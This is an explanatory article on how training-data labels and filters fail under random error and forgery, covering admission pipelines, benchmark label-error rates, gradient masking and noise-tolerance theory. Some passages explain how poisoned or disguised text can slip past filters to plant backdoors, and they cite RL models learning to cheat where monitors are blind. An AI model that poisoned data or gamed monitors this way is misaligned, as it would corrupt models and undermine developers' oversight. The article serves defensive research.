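# How source and class labels for training data fail under random error and forgery

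## What are source and class labels, and how do they decide which data a model learns from?

A machine-learning model learns its behaviour from a training set, a collection of texts, images or other items that a developer has assembled. A large language model's training set contains hundreds of millions of documents, and no one reads them all, so developers sort them by label. A *source label* is a statement of where an item came from or who produced it, such as a web domain, an author or a camera. A *class label* is a statement of what the item is, such as "truck", "spam" or "hazardous biology". Some items also come with a *provenance record*, a history of their origin, their changes and the people or programs that handled them. The *admission pipeline* consists of the steps that determine which collected items enter the training set, and most of those steps work by reading or assigning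 a label.

### One web page on its way to a model

Suppose a university publishes an article on how influenza spreads, with a comment section underneath. A crawler, a program that downloads web pages in bulk, stores the page with its address, which gives the page its source label. Another program then removes the menus and markup and keeps the plain text, which often includes the comments. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) simulated this step on stored pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive, and 71.9% of the comments they inserted remained in the extracted text.

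The web-text pipeline in *FLUX* (2026) first drops pages on adult domains, using only their addresses, and then labels the text itself. A classifier estimates how likely each page is to be English, and pages that score below 0.65 go to a separate multilingual collection. Further filters reject pages with too much repetition or an unusual share of common words like "the". A cleaning step removes boilerplate line by line and discards any page that loses more than 5% of its text. The influenza article would probably pass all these steps. But a developer worried about bioweapons may add a topic filter, which is more likely to reject the article because a harmless account of a virus shares much of its vocabulary with a dangerous one.

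Each of these checks applies an *admission rule*, which takes an item's labels and returns "admit" or "reject". When the label is a score, the rule is a threshold. For example, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, gave every document in a training corpus at Anthropic a harmfulness score and removed those that scored above a chosen value. Text that passes every rule enters the training set, and training adjusts the model to predict it. Most pages are rejected. In the simulation by Graf and colleagues, 28.8% of the pages with comments passed the first set of filters, 40.4% of those passed the language filter, and 47.1% of the remainder passed the quality filter, which left about one page in eighteen.

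### Letting in and keeping out

A developer can use labels to decide which material to let in. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) describes a corpus of public-domain and openly licensed text. For its question-answering and other task data, the compilers accepted a dataset only if an audit had found an open licence for it and its original sources were recognised public-domain ones. Developers often make this kind of decision for a whole source at once. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) describes a model that screens prompts for attempts to manipulate a chatbot. Its developers admitted training rows based on labels already in the datasets they had collected, or by one decision about an entire source, and every row inherited its source's label. The data had 464,092 rows and 19,551 source tags, so judging each row separately would have taken a lot of work.

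Labels are also used to keep material out. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) wanted a language model that knew little of the biology relevant to weapons. They listed 6,178 technical terms and flagged any document that contained two or more of them; the other 91.58% of their pretraining documents went in without further review. The strict version of the filter rejected every flagged document. The milder version used a threshold on a trained classifier's score to decide whether to reject each one. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, did something similar for hacking in October 2026 with its model Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the company removed cyber-related data from the training corpus and from the tasks on which the model practised by trial and reward. The model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's own hacking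 test, against 90.5% for a similar version without these measures. Because Moonshot changed both the texts and the practice tasks, the drop doesn't show how much filtering the texts achieved alone.

A forger's goal depends on how the developer uses the label. If the developer admits only pages from a list of trusted sources, someone who wants hostile text in the training set has to obtain a trusted label for it. A hazard filter admits every page it doesn't flag, so the forger only has to keep the text from being labeled hazardous.

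### The two errors, with numbers

An admission rule can *wrongly admit* an item the developer didn't want or *wrongly reject* one the developer did want. Say a crawl yields 1,000,000 documents, of which 10,000 are unwanted because they deal with hazardous biology. A labeller, human or automatic, catches 98% of the unwanted documents and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. The rule rejects every document the labeller flags.

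| | Rejected | Admitted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwanted documents | 9,800 | 200 | 10,000 |
| Good documents | 9,900 | 980,100 | 990,000 |
| All documents | 19,700 | 980,300 | 1,000,000 |

The rule reduces the share of unwanted documents from 1 in 100 in the crawl to about 1 in 4,900 in the training set, but it also rejects 9,900 good documents. Only about half of the rejected documents are unwanted (9,800 of 19,700). The labeller errs on just 1% of good documents, but good documents outnumber unwanted ones by 99 to 1.

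Let π be the share of documents that are unwanted, r the share of those that the labeller catches, and f the share of good documents that it wrongly flags. Then r is the *recall* and 1 − r is the miss rate. The *precision*, the share of flagged documents that are unwanted, is πr / (πr + (1 − π)f). If unwanted documents made up 1 in 1,000 of the crawl instead of 1 in 100, the same labeller would have a precision of about 9%. A precision figure from one corpus is therefore a poor guide to precision on a corpus with a different mix.

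Lowering a classifier's threshold catches more of the documents it is meant to remove, but also discards more harmless ones. The classifier that O'Brien and colleagues trained removed 2.02% of the documents in the last phase of training at a threshold of 0.5, and 4.96% at 0.0105. The best threshold depends on which error does more harm. They chose to over-filter, and losing the extra documents did little damage. The model with the strictest filter averaged 55.53% on four tests of general ability, against 56.05% for the unfiltered model, while its average on weapons-related biology questions fell from 39.66% to 29.90%. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), a study of how text about AI affects the models that learn from it, also over-filtered, using a keyword filter that flagged 9.30% of its pretraining data, though its authors think such a blunt rule is probably unsuitable for production. *FLUX*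 gives more weight to the losses, objecting that filtering whole documents throws out good passages along with the noisy pages around them. The influenza article, for example, might be removed because of the comments underneath it.

### Four ways for a label to fail

The arithmetic above treats every mistake by the labeller alike. It matters a good deal, however, why a label lets the developer down.

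Sometimes the label is missing. *IndustryLLM* (2026) describes a model for industrial purchasing with a corpus of about 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The largest part is some 60 billion tokens of general text, for which the paper lists the source corpora's names, versions and languages as unavailable. The developers of the chatbot screen checked licences for families of sources, and *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* lists the exact licence of each source as an open audit item. A missing label misleads nobody, but the developer has to pick a default.

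Other labels are *wrong by accident*, as when a tired annotator marks the influenza article as hazardous. This is *label noise*, and the probability that a label is wrong is the *noise rate*, written η. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, separates noise from attack by whether chance determines which examples are open to corruption, as it does under noise. In the simplest model, each label flips independently with the same probability η, below one half. Labels that rows inherit from a source don't fit that model well, because one mistaken decision about the source mislabels every row from it, even though nobody targeted a particular row.

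In *label forgery*, someone picks certain items and gives them a false source or class label, for instance by putting hostile text under the university's name or marking a hazardous article as harmless. In Diochnos's definition, the attacker chooses the targets and can make only a limited number of changes. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, reserves the term "label flipping" for attackers who can change the training labels and nothing else.

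The remaining case is a *true label on a compromised source*, a source whose content an attacker controls, wholly or in part. If someone posts hostile text in the comment section of the influenza article, the source label is still correct because the page does come from the university, so checking the label more carefully would not reveal the attack. Graf and colleagues found that 5.5% of pages with planted comments survived filtering, compared with 7.2% of pages with natural comments, a difference they don't regard as significant.

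Forgers and people who compromise sources usually aim for *data poisoning*, which means changing training data to change what the trained model does. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, divide such attacks into those that alter labels, those that alter content but keep its correct label, and those that alter both. A poisoner may try to create a *backdoor*, a behaviour that the model learns in training and shows only when the input contains a chosen trigger. Vassilev and colleagues give the example of a square of white pixels that makes an image classifier return whatever label the attacker wants.

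Developers can use cryptography to guard against forged source labels. A *cryptographic hash* is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if any bit of the file changes. Anyone who has kept the fingerprint of the influenza page can check whether a later copy is identical. A *digital signature* is a value that shows that a holder of a given secret key approved exactly these bytes. RAND's *Data Provenance* mentions hashes for checking integrity and signatures for authentication. Neither method evaluates the content, so the university could sign its page with the hostile comment on it.

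### Why a 2% miss rate says little about an attacker

The labeller in the worked example misses 2% of unwanted documents, averaged over the ordinary ones it was tested on. The misses are probably concentrated in kinds of writing it handles badly, perhaps because of unfamiliar vocabulary or an unusual format. Most authors who write this way do so by chance, but an author who wants to evade the labeller can do it deliberately. The labeller may miss close to 100% of documents that exploit these weaknesses.

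Graf and colleagues cite an experiment by Souly and colleagues in which 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in a language model. If those documents resembled ordinary unwanted ones, a 2% miss rate would let about five of them through. If the attacker had found a style that the labeller overlooks, all 250 would get in, and the developer's test would still show a 2% miss rate because the test documents would not have changed. Even a perfect recount of the whole crawl would show only 450 misses among 10,250 unwanted documents, or 4.4%, which might not alarm anybody. The attacker needs no inside access for this. In the threat model of Graf and colleagues, the attacker never sees the developer's pipeline but can run publicly released filtering tools on draft text.

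A filter's error rates depend on the documents it is applied to, even when no one is attacking it. Chen and colleagues tested their classifiers on synthetic documents, and the best was a large language model prompted with a description of harmful content. When they added it as a second check on real training data, the resulting model still did slightly better on questions about hazardous knowledge than a model trained without filtering. They suspect that the real documents differed too much from the synthetic ones. O'Brien and colleagues' term list reached a recall of 98.21% and a precision of 44.02% on a test set full of biology papers and web pages that the list had already flagged. Those figures imply that it flagged roughly 69% of the harmless documents in the test set, whereas it flagged 8.42% of all documents in the pretraining corpus. Because nearly all their expert-labelled examples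 were scientific papers, the team also worried that a classifier trained on them might not recognise the same knowledge in a lecture transcript or an exam, so they added training examples by having a language model rewrite papers in those forms.

To estimate the miss rate for attackers, a developer has to ask people to try to get documents past the labeller, and the estimate holds only for the methods those people thought of. Vassilev and colleagues describe a related field, the defence of finished models against manipulated inputs, in which researchers have repeatedly published defences that they had tested against fairly weak attackers and that stronger attacks later broke.

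## How often are labels wrong when nobody is attacking, and what does that do to a filter?

In well-known datasets, the measured share of wrong labels ranges from under 0.2% to over 15%. That range reflects differences in both label quality and how people checked the labels, so a rate is hard to interpret without knowing how it was measured.

### Class labels

*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) estimated error rates for ten test sets, the labelled collections used to score finished models. Checking every item would have cost too much, so an algorithm first flagged labels to which a trained model gave a low probability. Five crowd workers then reviewed each flagged item, except in the two largest datasets, where they reviewed a random sample of the flagged items. A label counted as wrong if fewer than three of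 the five workers agreed with it. On average across the datasets, 51% of the flagged labels were wrong, and the errors came to at least 3.3% of all labels. The true figure is probably higher, because nobody checked the labels the algorithm didn't flag.

Northcutt and colleagues found 2,916 wrong labels, or 5.8%, among the 50,000 validation images in ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) put the share at about 12% after a review of all 50,000. Seven annotators trained by the team drew a box around every object that a viewer would notice straight away and named its class, using suggestions from image models. They found objects from more than one class in a third of the images, and no object from any of the 1,000 classes in 3.8%. The team also revised class definitions along the way, so the higher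 rate reflects a different standard as well as a more thorough search.

In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) compared the new annotations with ReaL, an older relabelling of the same images in which raters accepted or rejected classes that models had proposed. Excluding images with an unsure annotation, Guo counted 11.1% of the original labels as wrong by the new annotations and 15.7% by ReaL. The two relabellings agree on whether the original label is right for only 86% of images, so they disagree with each other about as often as either finds a mistake. Annotators also change their minds. In an earlier case study that Volkov and colleagues describe, annotators re-examined difficult images on which GPT-4o's answer differed from theirs, and they accepted or incorporated its answer about half the time.

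| Labels | Who checked, and how | Share wrong | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 10,000 handwritten digits | Crowd workers, 100 flagged images | 0.15% | Northcutt and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10, 10,000 small photographs | Crowd workers, 275 flagged images | 0.54% | Northcutt and colleagues |
| The same CIFAR-10 images | Most common of about 50 votes per image | 0.8% | Guo |
| IMDB, 25,000 film reviews | Crowd workers, 1,310 flagged reviews | 2.9% | Northcutt and colleagues |
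| QuickDraw, 50 million sketches | Crowd workers, 2,500 of the flagged sketches | 10.1% | Northcutt and colleagues |
| ImageNet, 50,000 photographs | Crowd workers, 5,440 flagged images | 5.8% | Northcutt and colleagues |
| The same ImageNet images | Trained annotators, every image | about 12% | Volkov and colleagues |
| The same ImageNet images | Raters judging classes that models proposed | 15.7% | Guo |

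### Errors gather in hard cases

Label errors in ImageNet are spread very unevenly across images. Guo ran 66 classifiers on 50,000 ImageNet images and found 1,892 for which none predicted the given label. Among those with a clear annotation, 61% of the labels were wrong. By these figures, about a fifth of all the wrong labels are in under 4% of the images.

A classifier that names the right object is still marked wrong when the label is wrong, so this test would pick out wrong labels even if the images were easy. Volkov and colleagues used the corrected labels to make a fairer comparison. Among images with a single correct class, the general-purpose model GPT-5.4 named that class for 81% of those whose original label was right, but only 46% of those whose original label was wrong. So the photographs that people mislabelled years ago seem harder than the rest.

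Many of the mistakes follow a pattern. Northcutt and colleagues point out that a tiger is more likely to be mislabelled "cheetah" than "CD player". Volkov and colleagues traced one photograph labelled as a Saharan horned viper to a biologist in Utah, and the snake was a sidewinder, which looks nearly identical to a non-expert. Sometimes the mistake covers a whole group of objects. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) cites KITTI, a set of driving images in which the label "truck" includes buses. Mistakes caused by inattention are probably spread more evenly, and a majority vote among several annotators reduces them, but it does not correct a bias that the annotators share.

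Anyone who selects hard examples is therefore likely to collect label errors. ImageNet-Hard is a test set of images that an earlier model could not classify, and Guo found that 32% of its images from ImageNet have no correct label among the accepted answers. A developer who kept the training examples that current models get wrong would probably have a similar problem.

### Licences and topics

The Data Provenance Initiative audited the licences and attributions of widely used corpora and documented problems in both, including ambiguous and missing records, according to *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025). Because a licence usually covers a whole dataset, the error rate depends on whether datasets or rows are counted. If a developer collects 100 datasets and two carry the wrong licence, the error rate by dataset is 2%. But if those two datasets supply 40% of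 the training rows, the error rate by row is 40%.

The 98% recall and 44% precision of the term list that O'Brien and colleagues used also need care, because they measure something narrower than they appear to. About three quarters of the 30,330 test documents came from collections that experts had sorted, mostly scientific papers, or were a language model's rewrites of such documents. The rest were web pages, for which the standard was the judgement of another language model, Llama 3.3 70B. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) mistakenly attributes the two figures to a trained classifier.

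O'Brien and colleagues measured a precision of 58% on the expert-sorted documents and rewrites alone. Adding the web pages lowered it to 44%, because the list had already flagged all of them and every harmless page counted as a false alarm. The list also couldn't miss any hazardous page among them, so the 98% recall is evidence only about papers and rewritten papers. We can't use it to estimate how many hazardous web pages get past the filter because they contain fewer than two of the listed terms. The team had also extracted the terms from papers in the same collection as the test papers, which probably raised the recall a little.

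### A method that expects the filter to miss things

When a filter misses a document, the model trains on it as if it were wanted. Shilov and colleagues tried to limit the damage by controlling where in the model the unwanted knowledge ends up. Their method, *selective gradient masking*, is a version of *gradient routing*, which controls which parts of a network each training item may change. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues introduced the technique in *Gradient Routing* (2024).

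A network's behaviour depends on its parameters, which are millions or billions of adjustable numbers. For every training text, the training program computes a *gradient*, which gives the direction and size of the change in each parameter that would make the text easier to predict. Ordinary training then adjusts all the parameters accordingly. Selective gradient masking works differently:

1. Before training, the developer reserves a small part of every layer for the unwanted topic. In the first experiment this was 1 of 32 attention heads, the units that relate words in a text to one another, and 64 of the 2,048 hidden units in the layer's other main component.
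2. When a text has the label "unwanted", the whole network processes it, but the program sets the gradients of the general parameters to zero. Only the reserved parameters change.
3. When a text has a confident label of "wanted", the program switches the reserved parameters off, so that the rest of the network learns to do without them.
4. Texts with no label, or an uncertain one, train the whole network in the ordinary way.
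5. After training, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero, which deletes what they had learned.

If g_F is the gradient for the reserved parameters and g_R the gradient for the general ones, training uses (g_F, 0) for unwanted text, (0, g_R) for wanted text and (g_F, g_R) for unlabelled text. An unwanted document that the labeller misses is normally treated as unlabelled, so it can change the general parameters, and those changes remain after the reserved parameters are deleted. The method only helps if most of the learning from such documents goes into the reserved parameters anyway.

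### Removing Spanish from a bilingual model

Shilov and colleagues first trained a model with 64 million parameters on children's stories in English and Spanish, and tried to remove its knowledge of Spanish. Since they knew the language of every story, they could choose how much of the Spanish to leave unlabelled. For comparison, they trained ordinary models on the same data with the labelled Spanish filtered out. They measured *loss*, which is higher the worse a model predicts a text, so a successful removal gives a high loss on Spanish and a low one on English.

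When the filter missed even a little Spanish, the model's loss on Spanish dropped quickly. With masking, it dropped much more slowly. When 1% of the Spanish was unlabelled, the masked model's final loss on Spanish was almost the same as that of a model trained on perfectly filtered data. At 20%, the masked model had trained on about 144 million tokens of unlabelled Spanish, but its loss on Spanish matched that of an ordinary model trained on only 965,000. A filter would have to catch nearly 99.9% of the Spanish to do as well.

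Shilov and colleagues call the ratio of those two numbers, about 0.007, *leakage*. For a filter it is 1 by definition, because the model learns from everything the filter misses. In the 64-million-parameter model, leakage stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled. It was higher in smaller models, which suggests that masking may work better in larger ones, though 64 million parameters is still tiny.

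Masking also made the model somewhat worse at English than filtering did. At 1% unlabelled, its English loss was about what the filtered model had reached 80% of the way through training. The team also varied misses and false alarms together. At most settings masking removed the Spanish more thoroughly than filtering, and its advantage was largest when the labeller caught between 40% and 80% of the Spanish. Filtering did just as well when the labeller caught all of it.

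### Removing biology from a Wikipedia model

The second experiment used labels from a real classifier, Wikipedia's own topic classifier. The model had 254 million parameters and was trained on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia. Articles labelled as biology made up 3.7% of the text. An article on medicine can contain biology too, so labels for whole articles miss some of it even when nobody tampers with them. Shilov and colleagues compared masking with a weak filter, which dropped only the biology articles, and a strict filter, which also dropped articles on medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment.

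Masking produced the highest loss on biology. Differences in loss are hard to interpret, so the team converted each loss into the amount of computation an unfiltered model would need to reach it. A penalty of 95% means an unfiltered model would reach the same loss with 5% of the computation.

| | Biology | Related topics | General topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95–96% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 95–96% | 67% | −15% |
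| Selective gradient masking | 99% | 38% | 5% |

Elsewhere the paper reports that masking has a 6% penalty on general topics. Filtering has a negative penalty there because the computation saved on biology was used to train on more general text.

On these numbers the weak filter is a strong competitor to masking. It removed nearly as much biology knowledge, did less harm to related topics, and brought a gain on general ones. Shilov and colleagues accept that filtering might be practical in this case, but they argue that loss is only a rough proxy for what a model can do, and that a frontier model might learn a good deal from the few examples a filter misses. Masking held up well when they retrained the models on biology. The masked model and the strictly filtered model each needed 350 steps to get back to the unfiltered model's level. The weakly filtered model needed 325, and a model whose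 knowledge was suppressed after training needed 50.

The topic classifier also selected the biology articles for the test, so any kind of biology it misses will be missing from the test too. *DETER* (2026), which describes a method of training a model against unwanted medical text, mentions the same risk but does not settle how much missed documents weaken that method.

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) tried using a related form of routing to remove four topics from an 800-million-parameter model: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. When they labelled only half of the data, the model without its reserved modules predicted the removed topics as well as an ordinary model did 60% of the way through its training. A filtered model did as well as the ordinary model at 85%. Some of the remaining ability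 in both cases is probably general language skill learned from other text.

### Why unlabelled text ends up in the reserved parameters

No rule steers an unlabelled Spanish story towards the reserved parameters. The proposed explanation, from Cloud and colleagues, is *absorption*. The labelled stories train the reserved units to respond to Spanish. These units then respond to unlabelled Spanish stories too, and because their activity affects the prediction, their parameters receive large gradients. As the units get better at predicting Spanish, they respond more strongly to the next Spanish story and leave less error for the general parameters to correct.

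To test this, Shilov and colleagues switched off the masking in a trained model and measured how large the gradients from stories in each language were, relative to the parameters. In the reserved parameters, Spanish stories produced much larger gradients than English ones, as absorption predicts. In the general parameters, English stories produced only slightly larger gradients than Spanish ones. This small difference is hard to reconcile with such low leakage, and the team suspects that the direction of the changes matters as well as their size. Roland and colleagues also attribute their result to absorption but have not tested the explanation directly.

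### Items disguised on purpose

No adversary chose which items escaped the label in these experiments. The unlabelled Spanish stories resembled the labelled ones, and if absorption is the right explanation, masking worked because of that resemblance. Someone trying to get hazardous text past a labeller would make it look different from the labelled examples, which may or may not also keep it out of the reserved parameters. A text that teaches virology still has to convey virology, so the reserved units might respond to its content even if its style fooled the labeller. But an unfamiliar vocabulary or format might fail to activate those units, and then the general parameters would learn the material instead.

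The method has a clearer weakness in how it treats confident labels. It can absorb an unwanted text that has no label, but not one confidently labelled "wanted", because the reserved parameters are switched off for texts with that label and all the learning goes into the general ones. In the Spanish experiment, the texts confidently labelled "wanted" were all English. A forger who slipped hostile text in among them would bypass the protection entirely. A developer could make this harder by taking those texts only from a *trusted set*, a small dataset whose labels someone has verified independently.

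Low leakage is also less reassuring against an attack that needs very little text. The figure of 0.007 is for average learning from 144 million tokens, whereas Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor with 250 documents. And a backdoor may be unrelated to the topic for which the developer reserved parameters.

In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) came closer to adversarial conditions. They trained models with reinforcement learning, using monitors that detected some forms of cheating and always missed others. When they filtered out the detected cases, the models learned to cheat in the ways the monitors missed. Routing the detected cases into removable parameters largely prevented both detected and undetected cheating. However, the researchers designed the blind spots themselves and kept them simple, and they found only weak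 evidence of absorption. They also warn that the method can fail if what the removable parameters learn from detected cases does not carry over to undetected ones, and someone who disguises text would be trying to cause that failure.

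## Why can learning survive many random label errors but few chosen ones?

Random errors affect each kind of item in proportion to how common it is, so with enough data most labels for every kind of item are still correct. Someone who chooses where the errors go can put them all on one kind of item, where they outnumber the correct labels. Theorists have studied both situations since the 1980s, mostly for programs that learn a rule for giving each item one of two class labels.

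### Random errors at a single rate

*Learning From Noisy Examples* (Angluin and Laird, 1988) uses the example of a customs official who has to learn to recognise smugglers on sight. During training, the official searches every traveller to get a label for each one, then chooses a rule based on traits such as hairstyle and nervousness. If the rule has to classify at least 80% of travellers correctly, the permitted error ε is 0.2. The travellers seen in training may happen to be unusual, so the official also accepts a small probability δ, such as 0.02, that the rule will miss this target. A learner that meets this standard is *probably approximately correct*.

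With reliable labels, the official can choose any rule that fits every example. A single wrong label may leave no such rule, so Angluin and Laird choose the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels. They assume the simplest model of label noise, *random classification noise*, in which each label flips independently with the same probability η, which is below one half. If η were one half, the labels would carry no information about the correct ones.

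Let e be a rule's true error, the probability that it is wrong about a random item. The rule disagrees with an observed label in two cases. Either the rule is wrong and the label is right, which has probability (1 − η)e, or the rule is right and the label is wrong, which has probability η(1 − e). Adding these gives

observed disagreement = η + (1 − 2η)e.

| True error of the rule | Disagreement without noise | At 10% noise | At 40% noise |
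|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| 5% | 5% | 14% | 41% |
| 20% | 20% | 26% | 44% |

Noise raises every rule's expected disagreement and shrinks the differences between rules, but at any η below one half it doesn't change their order, so the best rule stays the best. Diochnos notes that this is true even if none of the available rules is perfect.

### How much more data random noise requires

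Smaller differences take more data to detect. On average, the correct rule and a rule with true error ε differ in disagreement by ε(1 − 2η). Suppose the sample is so large that every rule's measured disagreement is within half that distance of its expected value. Then no rule with an error of ε or more can beat the correct one. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its expected value, gives the probability that any one rule falls outside this margin. Adding up that probability over all N candidate rules shows that

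m ≥ 2 ln(2N/δ) / (ε²(1 − 2η)²)

examples are enough, provided that the correct rule is among the candidates. A developer who doesn't know η can put in an upper limit for it, as long as the limit is below one half.

Label noise at rate η multiplies the number of examples the formula requires by 1/(1 − 2η)². This factor is about 1.6 at 10% noise, 25 at 40% and 2,500 at 49%. If a developer has a million candidate rules, wants an error below 5% and accepts a 1% chance of failure, the formula gives about 15,300 examples without noise, 23,900 at 10% noise and 382,000 at 40%. Fewer examples may be enough, since these numbers are upper bounds. If the developer knew that every label was right, about 370 examples would do, because one mistake would be enough to discard a rule. Laird also found a tighter bound for noisy labels, which grows with 1/ε instead of 1/ε².

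The developer can estimate the noise rate from the noisy data. The correct rule disagrees with a share η of the labels, and no other rule is expected to disagree with fewer, so the lowest disagreement in a large sample should be close to η. Angluin and Laird's procedure tries upper bounds on η of 1/4, 3/8, 7/16 and so on, with a larger sample each time, and stops when the lowest disagreement in the sample supports the bound.

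Finding the rule with the fewest disagreements can still take too long. Angluin and Laird proved that the search is NP-hard even for rules that only require certain features to be present, so a method that is fast in all cases is unlikely. For these rules and a broader family, they gave a fast method that avoids this search by testing each condition separately instead of comparing whole rules.

### Errors that vary by item or by class

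The rate of real labelling errors varies from item to item. In ImageNet, for example, errors are more common in hard photographs. *Massart noise* allows for this by giving each item x its own flip probability η(x), up to a limit η_b that is below one half.

The correct rule still has the lowest expected disagreement with the labels, because every item is more likely to get a right label than a wrong one. Being wrong about item x raises a rule's expected disagreement on that item by 1 − 2η(x), which is at least 1 − 2η_b. According to *Noise in Classification* (2020), this minimum increase is why a learner needs a number of examples proportional to 1/ε, rather than the 1/ε² it would need if it could assume nothing about the noise.

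Random errors can, however, change the ranking of imperfect rules. Suppose rule A is wrong about 10% of items, whose labels have a 45% noise rate, and rule B is wrong about 5%, whose labels are all reliable. A's mistakes add one percentage point to its rate of disagreement with the labels, and B's add five. A therefore looks better, although it makes twice as many mistakes.

Fast methods were also much harder to find for Massart noise. A halfspace is a simple rule that adds up weighted features and compares the total with a threshold. *Near-Optimal Statistical Query Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (2020) reports that until shortly before, nobody knew whether a fast method could learn halfspaces with even 49% error when the noise was at most 1%. Diakonikolas and Gouleakis (2019), in *Distribution-Independent PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Massart Noise*, describe a fast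 method with an error of at most η + ε. Diochnos points out that this error counts disagreements with the noisy labels, so the guarantee is weaker than a small error on the true labels.

The noise rate has to be below one half for every item, and a low average isn't enough. Angluin and Laird show this with two items, a and b, which both belong to the class being learned. Item a makes up 10% of the data and has a noise rate of 60%, while item b makes up 90% and has a noise rate of 48%. The average noise rate is 49.2%, so the correct rule disagrees with 49.2% of labels. A rule that wrongly excludes a disagrees with only 47.2%, and more data would make it clearer that this rule fits the labels better. Systematic labelling errors have the same effect. For example, the buses labelled "truck" in KITTI have an error rate of 100%, however low the average across the dataset is.

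*Class-conditional noise* has a separate error rate for each true class. Suppose 100 of 1,000 documents are hazardous, and the labeller marks 60% of the hazardous ones as harmless and 5% of the harmless ones as hazardous. The correct rule disagrees with 105 labels, while a useless rule that calls everything harmless disagrees with only 85. Diochnos mentions that a rate could realistically exceed one half when the labels come from an earlier model that is biased about some part of the data.

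A developer can still find the correct rule from the labels in this example by minimising the *balanced error*, which is the average of a rule's error rates on the two labelled classes. The correct rule disagrees with the labels on 53% of the 85 documents labelled hazardous and 7% of the 915 labelled harmless, so its balanced error is about 30%. The useless rule has a balanced error of 50%. *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (2019) credits Menon and colleagues with the general result that the same rule minimises balanced error on noisy and on clean labels. A developer who knows both noise rates can also change the penalty for each kind of mistake so that training on noisy labels leads to the same rule as training on clean ones. *Making Risk Minimization Tolerant to Label Noise* (2014) describes one such correction, and *Learning with Noisy Labels*, by Natarajan, Dhillon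 and colleagues, gives two. These methods work if the noise rates add up to less than one and each rate applies evenly to its whole class.

### An adversary who has to wait for a chance

In *malicious classification noise*, an adversary wants the learner to fail. Chance still determines which labels the adversary can flip, each with probability η. The adversary decides whether to flip each of these labels based on the item and everything that came before it.

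The adversary gains nothing by choosing which open labels to flip if the learner minimises disagreements. Diochnos presents a proof of this result, which is due to Sloan. The proof starts with a sample in which every open label has flipped, as it would under random noise, and which is large enough for the correct rule to have fewer disagreements than every bad one. The adversary then changes some of those labels back. Each restored label removes one disagreement from the correct rule and at most one from any other rule, so the correct rule's lead never shrinks. Flipping every open label is therefore the most harmful option, and the sample-size formula for random noise still holds. The theorem assumes that the correct rule is one of a finite number of candidates and that the learner is given an upper limit on η below one half.

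An adversary can do far more damage if it can replace whole examples, both item and label, which is called *malicious noise*. Kearns and Li proved in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* that if the rate of malicious noise is ε/(1 + ε) or higher, no learner can guarantee an error below ε. To guarantee an error below 10%, for example, the noise rate must be below 1/11, or about 9.1%, however much data or computing power the learner has.

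Diochnos gives a short version of the proof. Translated into a filter for hazardous documents, it runs as follows:

1. Only two documents ever occur. The common one makes up 90% of the honest data and the rare one 10%.
2. There are two candidate rules. Both call the common document harmless, but rule A calls the rare one harmless and rule B calls it hazardous. A learner that picks the wrong rule has an error of 10%, which is just too high.
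3. Whenever the adversary gets a chance, they submit the rare document with the wrong label.
4. At a noise rate of 1/11, honest copies of the rare document make up 10/11 × 10% = 1/11 of the data. The forged copies also make up 1/11.

| What the learner receives | If rule A is correct | If rule B is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Common document, "harmless" | 81.8% | 81.8% |
| Rare document, "harmless" | 9.1% (honest) | 9.1% (forged) |
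| Rare document, "hazardous" | 9.1% (forged) | 9.1% (honest) |

The learner receives the same mixture whichever rule is correct, so no method can succeed in both cases. If the noise rate is higher than 1/11, the adversary can submit honest examples on some turns to produce the same mixture. The proof works for any collection containing two rules that agree about one item and disagree about another, as almost any useful collection does.

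Random noise at the same rate would mislabel only one in eleven copies of the rare document. The adversary in the proof can act only at random times. But by replacing items, the adversary can in effect choose where the errors go and put them all on the rare document.

A developer who trains a filter only on documents labelled "wanted" can run into the same limit without any adversary. Kearns and Li showed, for all the kinds of rule they studied, that a learner that sees examples of only one class and knows only an upper limit on the noise rate can't tolerate random noise at a rate of ε/(1 + ε) or above. Such a learner can't tell an unwanted document mislabelled "wanted" from a rare wanted one. With examples of both classes, the tolerable rate of random noise returns to almost one half.

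One way to soften the limit is to allow random answers. A rule that tosses a coin for the rare document is wrong about it half the time, so its expected error is 5% instead of 10%. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) extends this idea to rules in general. At noise rate η, a learner with fixed answers can guarantee an error of about η/(1 − η) at best, while the paper's method, which allows random answers, can get as close as desired to half of that. An earlier proof had already shown that no learner can guarantee a lower error.

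### An adversary who picks the places

*PAC Learning with Nasty Noise* introduced a stronger adversary, who sees the entire sample before deciding which examples to change. Suppose two rules disagree only about one kind of item, which makes up a fraction 2η of the data. The adversary can flip half the labels on those items, changing a fraction η of all labels, so that the learner cannot tell which rule is correct. A learner that must commit to one answer may then have an error of 2η.

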